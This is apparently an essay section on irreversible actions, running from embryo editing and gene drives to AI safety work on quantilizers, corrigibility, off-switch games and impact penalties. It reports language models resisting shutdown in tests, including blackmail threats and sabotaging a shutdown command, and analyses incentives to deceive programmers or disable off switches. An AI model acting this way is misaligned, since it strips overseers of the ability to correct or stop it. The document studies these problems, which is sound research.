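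The technical case for these bans is getting weaker. In June 2026 a Columbia University group led by Dieter Egli released a study of base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that the group detected no chromosomal damage in the embryos but called clinical use premature. The biologist Knoepfler responded by calling for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026). Devyn Smith and Tim Hunt want at least ten years without any use, as they write in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026).

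At least two American companies hope to be ready sooner. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Its founder, Cathy Tie, told NPR in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) that she hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its ban. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article on Bibaleze.si that relays British and American press reports. Preventive's founder says the company has no current plans to implant an embryo. The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism".

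Most families would lose little by waiting. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) with embryo testing already lets most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease choose an embryo without it, and only very rarely would every embryo inherit the disease. Meanwhile, researchers can find many editing errors through experiments on embryos, without a pregnancy. But waiting would harm some couples. NPR describes a 38-year-old woman with an inherited condition that leads to bowel cancer. She and her husband got one healthy embryo from several rounds of IVF, but she miscarried. A ten-year moratorium would probably outlast her chance of having a biological child.

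### How long one edit lasts

In population genetics the likely fate of a single edit is to disappear. Suppose that one person carries a neutral variant, one that neither helps nor harms, in one of their two copies of a gene. In a population of *N* people there are 2*N* copies. If the population stays the same size and people mate at random, all the copies in the distant future will descend from just one of today's, and each has the same chance of being that one. The variant's chance of ever becoming universal is therefore

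1/(2*N*)

With eight billion people, that chance is one in 16 billion. Even if it happened, it would take about 4*N* generations on average, far longer than the age of the universe.

Loss is much faster. In a steady population each copy leaves one copy on average in the next generation, but some carriers have no children and others happen to pass on their unedited copy. If the number passed on varies at random around one (a Poisson distribution), the chance *x* that the variant has vanished by a given generation follows from the chance one generation earlier:

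*x*ₜ₊₁ = e^(*x*ₜ − 1), starting from *x*₀ = 0

This gives a 37% chance that the variant has vanished after one generation, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Each of Nana's two variants is a single copy of this kind. A harmful variant tends to vanish sooner, although one that harms only people with two copies can persist unnoticed. A helpful variant usually vanishes too. One that gave its carriers 1% more surviving children would have only about a 2% chance of becoming established.

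These figures would change if gene editing became an industry. A neutral variant's chance of eventually replacing all other versions equals its share of all the copies, and a variant with a million carriers will not disappear by chance in a few generations. If clinics made the same edit in a tenth of all embryos in every generation, the unedited version would fall below 10% after 22 generations, or about 550 years. Lander's worry about a permanent mark is therefore weak for one family's edit but much stronger for a popular one. Even then, people could reverse the edit, since laboratories have the old sequence on file and could edit it back in.

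### Gene drives

A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. In the common design, the inserted DNA includes the instructions for CRISPR, which cuts the matching chromosome at the same spot. The cell repairs the break by copying the drive into it. The carrier then has two copies, so it passes one to nearly every offspring.

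Let *u* be the share of the population without the drive. Under ideal conditions an offspring lacks it only if both parents do, so with random mating the share is squared in each generation:

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ²

If 1% of the population carries the drive at the start, *u* is 0.99. The share of carriers rises slowly at first, to under 8% after three generations, then reaches 47% after six and 92% after eight. After nine generations, *u* is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.006, so over 99% carry the drive.

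Nine human generations take more than two centuries, and gene drives usually target pests with short lives, such as the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) gave caged mosquito populations a drive that makes females sterile. It reached every insect within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations died out. Real drives often spread less well than the formula predicts, because a cell sometimes rejoins the cut ends instead of copying the drive. The same faulty repair produced the twins' deletions, and it can leave a sequence that the drive no longer recognises.

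Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a second drive could overwrite the first if it caused trouble. By the same arithmetic, this reversal drive would need another nine generations, and it would not fully restore the original sequence because the cutting machinery would stay in the genome. Vella and colleagues (2017) modelled several such countermeasures and found that under some conditions the first drive persists alongside the countermeasure, or the two rise and fall in cycles.

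Another approach is to build a drive that eventually stops spreading. In a daisy-chain drive, element C causes B to spread and B causes A to spread. Nothing drives C, so it is inherited normally and gradually disappears, especially if it reduces the organism's fitness. B then loses its advantage, and later A does too. This limits the spread in advance, which is a better safeguard than a remedy that has to spread through the wild population after the first drive.

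Neither design would restore what the drive had already destroyed. If the first drive wiped out a species, no animals would be left to carry the reversal. If it only reduced the species' numbers for twenty generations, its predators might have starved in the meantime, and reversing the drive would not bring them back.

### What a population can undo and a person cannot

An ordinary heritable edit in humans has no gene drive to spread it, and a family can stop passing it on. A carrier with one edited copy passes it to half of their children on average, and could use IVF and embryo testing to choose an embryo without it. Nana, with both copies altered, would probably pass an altered copy to every child, but her children could use the same method to avoid passing it on. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and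 Arthur Caplan argue that emerging molecular methods of reversing edits undermine the ban on heritable editing itself.

Undoing an edit across a population would therefore take modest effort, provided that somebody keeps track of who carries it, but tracking is difficult. BioEdge's *NEJM debates repairing human germlines* summarises the philosopher Bryan Cwik's argument that researchers would have to monitor edited children, their children and their grandchildren, because subtle effects may take two or three generations to appear. Nobody can consent to monitoring on behalf of people who do not yet exist, and any of them may refuse it. A descendant who doesn't know about the edit has no reason to test for it.

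Even perfect records would not help the edited person, because the change may be in nearly every cell of the body and no existing treatment could correct them all. Gene therapy might one day repair a particular organ, but it could not undo a childhood spent ill. If the edit harms the twins, it has left them worse off than they would have been, because the same egg and sperm could have produced each of them without it. The people whom a changed past would create would have no such straightforward complaint. Reversal methods address the fear about the gene pool, but not the objection that the edit may harm the person who carries it.

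### The germline as a precedent for AI

In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Aguirre (2024) argues that nobody should train AI systems that outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. To counter the common view that AI progress is unstoppable, he lists technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. Human germline engineering is one of them, along with cloning, eugenics and advanced bioweapons.

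The restraint shown over heritable gene editing counters the claim that technological development is inexorable. Skilled researchers in many countries have been able to make edited babies for about a decade, and almost all have held back. But this is much weaker evidence that restraint would succeed in AI.

The greatest difference between gene editing and AI is how much people would give up by holding back. Ranisch (2019), in *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis*, confirms that some couples could have a healthy biological child only through editing, but they are few. AI has customers in nearly every trade. Aguirre himself cites a forecast that spending on AI infrastructure will exceed a trillion dollars within a few years, while Preventive has raised $30 million. Several leading AI companies were founded to build general AI, whereas the norm against germline editing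 is older than any company that wants to break it. Aguirre replies that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it wants from systems below his limit. If so, humanity would give up little, but a company that stopped alone would still lose ground to its rivals.

Training frontier AI models is easier to restrict than editing embryos in one respect, because few organisations have the vast amount of computing hardware it takes, whereas a small team with forged ethics papers could edit embryos. This is why Aguirre proposes a cap on the computation used in training. The advantage may shrink, since he notes that developers need considerably less computation if they start from an existing model.

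Heritable gene editing and AI training are both only partly visible to outsiders. He Jiankui worked in secret until a journalist found his entry in a clinical trials registry, and a gene-edited child looks like any other. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an inspector outside can't tell what its owner is training.

Critics can also say that "declined" is the wrong word. The 2015 summit set conditions for germline editing and the 2017 report described how trials might begin, so it may only have been postponed, and the postponement is only now under commercial pressure. Concern about one technology also doesn't guarantee restraint about the other. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a conference of embryo-editing enthusiasts at a Berkeley centre that is a base for a community known for its worries about AI. A defender of Aguirre's comparison can accept all this,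 since a delay of some decades would give Aguirre much of what he wants.

The two cases differ most in how fast a breach spreads. The known breach of the germline norm produced three children, and any edits they pass on will spread one generation at a time and probably vanish, whereas software can be copied in minutes. Aguirre expects people to lose control of systems beyond his limit. If he is right, a ban on building them would have to hold far better than the germline ban he offers as a precedent.

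## The Outcome Pump, a machine whose undo button fails

Software can act as quickly as it spreads, which may leave nobody time to correct it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early warning about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is over. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

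Wiener was as concerned about missing information as about missing controls. People with locomotor ataxia have sound muscles but cannot stand, because they can't feel where their limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a machine with a working off switch may not know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener thought people might often understand what a machine had been doing only long after it had finished.

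Yudkowsky later imagined a machine whose user can't stop it despite noticing the problem in time, unlike Wiener's factory owner, who could stop his machine but notices too late.

### A wish for distance

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, a pocket device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you set it to reset time unless a coin lands heads, and then flip the coin, you will see heads. The story's physicists hold that a future containing a reset is inconsistent and never happens, as in the single-history accounts of time travel, so nobody lives through the failed attempts. You can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If that chance is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

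In the story you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your mother is inside. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. You reach for it, but a burning beam falls on you first.

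Yudkowsky then tries to repair the wish. If you rule out explosions, your mother may fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each repair rules out only one way for the wish to go wrong. You also care about her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser extent, the family dog, but none of these are part of the wish. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

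In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people were citing it as a claim that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand or predict human values. He called that a misreading. The essay is about how complex those values are, meaning how long a full description of them would have to be, and that complexity affects what it takes to give a machine the right goals. A language model's ability to predict that nobody wants their mother blown up therefore doesn't refute the essay. That knowledge would help you only if it affected which futures the pump resets.

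### What the regret button selects

Every future has a prior probability, which is its chance of happening without the pump. It survives only if no reset occurs, so its weight is

weight = prior probability × (1 − reset probability)

An outcome's final probability is its share of the total weight. For the coin, tails has a weight of 0.5 × 0.99 and heads has a weight of 0.5 × 0.01, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of tails.

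Yudkowsky gives no such figures for the fire, so the ones below are invented. A rescuer on foot takes your mother only a few metres from the building, so the chance of a reset is high. An explosion throws her much farther. We assume that you always press the button after an explosion if you can.

| Outcome | Prior probability | Reset probability | Weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
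| Rescue on foot | 0.001 | 0.9999 | 10⁻⁷ | 1% |
| Explosion, and you press the button | 0.01 | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0001% |
| Explosion that disables you | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 99% |

Your mother stays inside in all the remaining futures. If their reset probability is also 1 − 10⁻⁹, they add too little weight to matter.

Without the pump, an explosion that leaves you able to press the button is a thousand times as likely as one that disables you; with the pump, it is almost a million times less likely. Although nothing in the device targets you, the beam falls on you because futures in which you press the button hardly ever survive, and the beam stops you from pressing it.

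Without the button, the explosion would be even more certain, but it would disable you in only about 0.1% of cases. Adding the button raises that to 99%, and your mother's chance of rescue only from 0.001% to 1%.

The Outcome Pump's undo button can fail because the machine changes which futures occur. Before starting the pump, you would expect its results to take almost no effort to undo, since one press cancels any result you dislike. That is true only in futures where you can press the button. You could add a reset for any future in which you are hurt, but the probability would then shift to futures in which the button jams or smoke hides what has happened.

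### When good enough is enough

The wish for distance is an unbounded objective, because 200 metres always scores better than 20. If anywhere outside the building were good enough, a rescue on foot and an explosion that disables you would have the same chance of a reset, so only their prior probabilities would matter. With priors of 0.001 for the rescue and 0.00001 for the explosion, the rescue would be 100 times as likely.

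With this bounded objective, the button does what its designer intended. Without it, an explosion that leaves you unhurt would also count as a success, and it would beat the rescue by 10 to 1. The chance of a rescue on foot in each case is:

| Objective | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| The farther away, the better | 0.001% | 1% |
| Anywhere outside is enough | 9% | 99% |

Your mother is fairly safe only with both changes. The bounded objective removes the extra reward for strange outcomes, and the button removes bad outcomes that you notice in time. But Wiener's problem remains. If she walks out and then dies a week later from the smoke, the button doesn't help, because you had no reason to press it.

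Yudkowsky's claim that no wish to the pump is safe is too strong for wishes that would probably come true anyway. If a fire crew were close enough to make the prior probability of a rescue one half, even the wish for distance would end in a rescue about 83% of the time. His warning applies best to unlikely wishes, which come true in few ordinary futures, but people would most want the machine for those wishes.

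### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a general way to limit how hard a system optimises. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to the original weights. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

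Discarding everything outside the top fraction makes each remaining action more likely, but only by a factor of 1/*q*. If *D*(*a*) is the base probability of an action and *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's, then

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top hundredth at most a hundred times. The Outcome Pump has no such limit, and in the example it made the explosion that disables you 99,000 times as likely as before.

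Suppose a planner can choose among the futures in the fire example and ranks them as the pump does. The explosion that disables you comes first, followed by the rescue on foot, and then the futures in which your mother stays inside. With *q* at 0.001, a quantilizer picks the rescue 99% of the time. With *q* at 0.01, it leaves her in the building about 90% of the time, and with *q* at 0.00001, it always picks the explosion. The designer has to choose *q* without knowing where the disasters are in the ranking.

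The guarantee also depends on the base distribution, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a plan takes ten steps, and at each step a person would take the highest-scoring action a tenth of the time. The person would take all ten of those actions in a row once in ten billion attempts, but a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth at each step would take them every time.

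Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the written objective mainly leaves out costs and so overstates how well an action will turn out. If the objective may instead understate this, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the written objective differed from the real one. A car rewarded for moving to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the full optimisers on the real objective in all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot. The guarantee applied only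 to pinball, where the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Carey's quantilizers were small programs that copied the highest-scoring human demonstrations. According to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### The shutdown problem

A machine with a bounded objective may still resist being stopped. Fetching one cup of coffee is a bounded task, but as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Nobody plans the beam's fall in Yudkowsky's story, but an AI that foresaw the guard's decision could arrange something similar.

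In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned this into a formal problem. A corrigible agent, in their sense, must accept correction, must not deceive its programmers, and must repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It should also remain correctable as it modifies itself or builds other agents. They studied the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if somebody presses the button, have no incentive to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise do its job. Any agents it builds should obey the button too.

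Suppose that the agent gets a score of 100 for doing its job and *c* for shutting down after a press, and that the chance of a press is 50%. By deceiving its programmers, it could lower that chance to 10%, at a cost of 5 points of work:

Leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *c*

Preventing a press: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × *c*

The agent gains from deception if *c* is below 88.75. A higher reward for shutting down removes that incentive but can give the agent a reason to seek shutdown. If it could raise the chance of a button press to 90% for the same loss of reward, it would do so whenever *c* was above 101.25. It might even do something harmful so that its programmers would shut it down. The safe range for *c* narrows as the agent loses less reward by interfering, and if it loses none, only a *c* of exactly 100 is safe.

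At that value the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. This removes its reason to interfere but gives it no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements.

They also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They write that if a toaster burns the bread, the answer is not to add a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. The Regret Button is such a penalty, and it fails to cover the falling beam.

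*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control and reached its own off switch, it would press the switch and do nothing else. Goldstein accepts that such a system has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared.

### Treating the button as evidence

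The Outcome Pump treats a press of its button only as a bad outcome to avoid. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that treats a press as information. The robot aims to give a human what she wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. A rational human will let it proceed if the action is good for her and switch it off otherwise.

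Suppose that the robot puts a 90% chance on the action being worth 60 to her and a 10% chance on a loss of 60:

Acting at once: 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 60 = 48

Waiting for her decision: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54

The robot does better by leaving its off switch alone. This is another case of quasi-option value, since the human's decision gives the robot new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human to decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result.

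Real people make mistakes. If the human in this example decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 54 − 60*e*, so waiting is better than acting only if *e* is below 10%. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot favours acting, it defers only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

The paper's version is more realistic, because its human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting is

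Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here E[*π*′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow an action depends on its value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if her decisions were random. Waiting is worthwhile only if the information in her decisions is worth more than that loss.

A confident robot may therefore be right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red button. But a robot that was confident and wrong about an adult's wishes would ignore its off switch for the same reason.

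Making the robot as uncertain as possible is no solution, because it would then do little useful work. The loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore need the robot's uncertainty to match how much it knows, which is hardest to check when the robot knows things they do not.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the off-switch problem as a standard game of incomplete information, in which chance sets the value of the action and only the human knows it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls an earlier reformulation of this type rigorous but artificial, and instead uses a game in which one player's move gives the other information.

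Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty about the goal. They describe an AI that aims to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and is unsure only about what produces it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty would not lead it to question whether its designers had correctly defined what it should learn.

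Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another weakness in their game, where the robot can learn only from the human's decision. A robot that could get the same information elsewhere might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is an obstacle to any agent that treats its goal as settled, though it accepts that uncertainty about the goal can reverse this. It also takes seriously Paul Christiano's suggestion that developers could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference in training and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. If he is right, the paper's conjecture holds only where that training doesn't carry over to unfamiliar situations, and how often that happens is an open question.

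### How far the theorems reach

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the philosopher Thornley's proof that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better when nobody presses it.

Thorstad argues that this result leaves out the information an agent would get from a request to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that cares about human wishes may therefore prefer to comply, even if it would have preferred to continue if nobody had asked.

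Thorstad makes a similar objection to a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that training leaves an agent equally likely to have any goal that fits its past behaviour. In a new situation where the agent has many ways to keep running, most of those goals would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that learning doesn't work like this, since someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone even if they have never seen one.

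These objections are strong against the claim that the theorems alone establish that AI systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but they don't show that training will give those systems the right concerns. An agent with the Outcome Pump's objective would treat even an urgent request only as a warning that someone might soon interfere.

Thorstad also criticizes one proposed remedy. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to be neutral about how long they run, while making good use of whatever time they get. Their agents learned to do this almost perfectly while collecting coins in small grid worlds. But a neutral agent is as likely to choose a short run as a long one, even if the long run would collect far more coins. Thorstad points out that the amount lost this way has no upper limit. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how strongly systems trained in the usual way resist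 shutdown.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test this on language models, and Thorstad reviews the results. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In a 2026 study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen leading models solve mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. With no instruction to accept shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided it and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When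 the instruction put shutdown ahead of everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

The task involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained after an instruction to comply came from one model. The three models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions told them to shut down by continuing to run the command. The models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system.

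## Training AI systems to keep options open

A robot that is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains many other things that nobody thought to list. An impact penalty is meant to cover them all at once by reducing the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, or what remains possible in it.

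The penalty is meant to keep an agent with a mistaken goal from doing anything permanent before its designers notice and correct the mistake. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward, watch what the agent does and then correct the reward. If a factory robot has already wrecked expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. The penalty therefore protects the option of changing the goal, an option that a planner certain of its goal would consider worthless.

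### The box in the corner

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated grids in which an agent learns by trial and error. The best-known test comes from a suite that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. A box stands between the agent and a goal square, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, so an ordinary agent takes the short route.

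Penalising the agent if it can no longer return to its starting state doesn't help with the box, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent that pushes the box right and then back ends up on the other side of it, so it never recovers the exact starting state. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent still takes the shorter one. The penalty is also no larger for a hundred broken vases than for one.

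Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, depends on how many states the agent has put out of reach:

*d*(*x*, *b*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0)

Here *x* is the current state and *b* is the baseline state it is compared with. *S* is the set of all possible states, |*S*| is their number, and the sum runs over every state *s* in *S*. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents newly reachable states from cancelling out lost ones. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus *β* × *d*, where *β* sets how heavily impact counts.

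Suppose that a world has ten states. The agent can reach all ten from the baseline but only six after pushing the box into the corner, so *d* is (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4. If the safe detour costs 0.1 in reward and closes off nothing, the agent takes it when

0.4 × *β* > 0.1, and therefore *β* > 0.25

If the detour itself closes off one state, the difference between the routes shrinks to 0.3, and *β* has to exceed one third.

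The weight can also be too high. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. If the omelette is worth 1 and making it also closes off four of the ten states, the agent makes it only if *β* is below 2.5. With any weight between 0.25 and 2.5, the agent spares the box and still makes the omelette. Such a range may not exist for every set of tasks, since a task may be worth little and still require a permanent change.

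A refined version of the penalty also counts states that have become harder to reach. If getting from *x* to *s* takes *N* steps, *R*(*x*, *s*) is 0.99^*N*. Moving a state from one step away to 71 steps away adds about half as much to the penalty as making it unreachable. The penalty is therefore a rough measure of how many steps it takes to undo an action.

Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the scores are averages over 20 runs. A score of 0 means the unsafe behaviour and 1 means the best possible result. In the test with the box, an agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did one penalised for losing the baseline state. An agent penalised using relative reachability scored close to 1. But for every penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences. A designer who had such a measure outside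 the laboratory could use it as the reward.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

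*R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. The sums are over all the auxiliary goals, and *λ* is the penalty weight. The division makes the penalty independent of the units.

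The designer doesn't need to know the right goal to choose the auxiliary ones. Turner and colleagues generated them by assigning every state a random value between 0 and 1. They used 30 auxiliary goals in most tests, but five were enough to save the box. They attribute this to correlation between the values of different goals. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the right one.

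The experiments used five simulated worlds, each testing for a different unwanted behavior. The agent could push a box into the corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. Further tests removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered.

| Version | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
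|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Baseline is the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Baseline is never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalty for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Looks only one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
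| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, partly to discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent that disables the switch can achieve almost any goal better than one that is shut down, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem with their own measure when they used inaction as the baseline.

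Even the penalty on gains fails if the agent compares only the next step. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with each later step worth 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch a step later. The measured change is therefore only 1, although disabling the switch makes a difference of almost 250. Full AUP avoids this error by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice, which requires an accurate model of the world.

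Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same design choices. The table is therefore better evidence for those choices than for using random goals instead of reachable states.

### What counts as doing nothing

In the pallet world, an agent whose baseline was the starting state got in a person's way. Krakovna and colleagues show the same problem in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes it off the belt, although doing so gets the agent to its goal no faster. That agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

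A better baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing throughout. The customer then eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a different problem when the task is to save something. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Because the vase is broken in the baseline, the agent keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. It therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

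Full AUP uses what Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline, in which the agent compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing from undoing it. This baseline also removes the incentive to make useful corrections. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that leaves the house to go shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and doesn't reduce the penalty if it closes the door behind it.

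Krakovna and others later suggested allowing all offsetting but continuing to reward the agent while its task remains complete, so that it has no incentive to undo its own success. Lindner and colleagues object that rewarding an agent after it finishes gives it an incentive to avoid shutdown, and they regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent then isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A designer could use "keep following the road" as the baseline instead, but would need a similar rule for every kind of task.

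Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had considered a more radical baseline in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), a world in which nobody ever switches the AI on. They wanted a powerful AI to be safe even with a badly chosen goal, because the world would stay much as it would have been without the AI. Such an AI would also be of little use, so they looked for ways to let a chosen benefit through. In one proposal, two AIs each supply one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates its impact on the assumption that the other produces nothing, in which case its own coordinate would change very little, but the two coordinates together allow the laser to save the Earth. The same method would let two low-impact systems cause a disaster together, so its safety depends on people choosing the combination well.

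### SafeLife

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and gridworlds have dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) is a harder test, with billions of states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns points for creating or removing cells of certain colours. A safety score, hidden from the agent, measures how much the agent has disturbed green patterns unrelated to its task.

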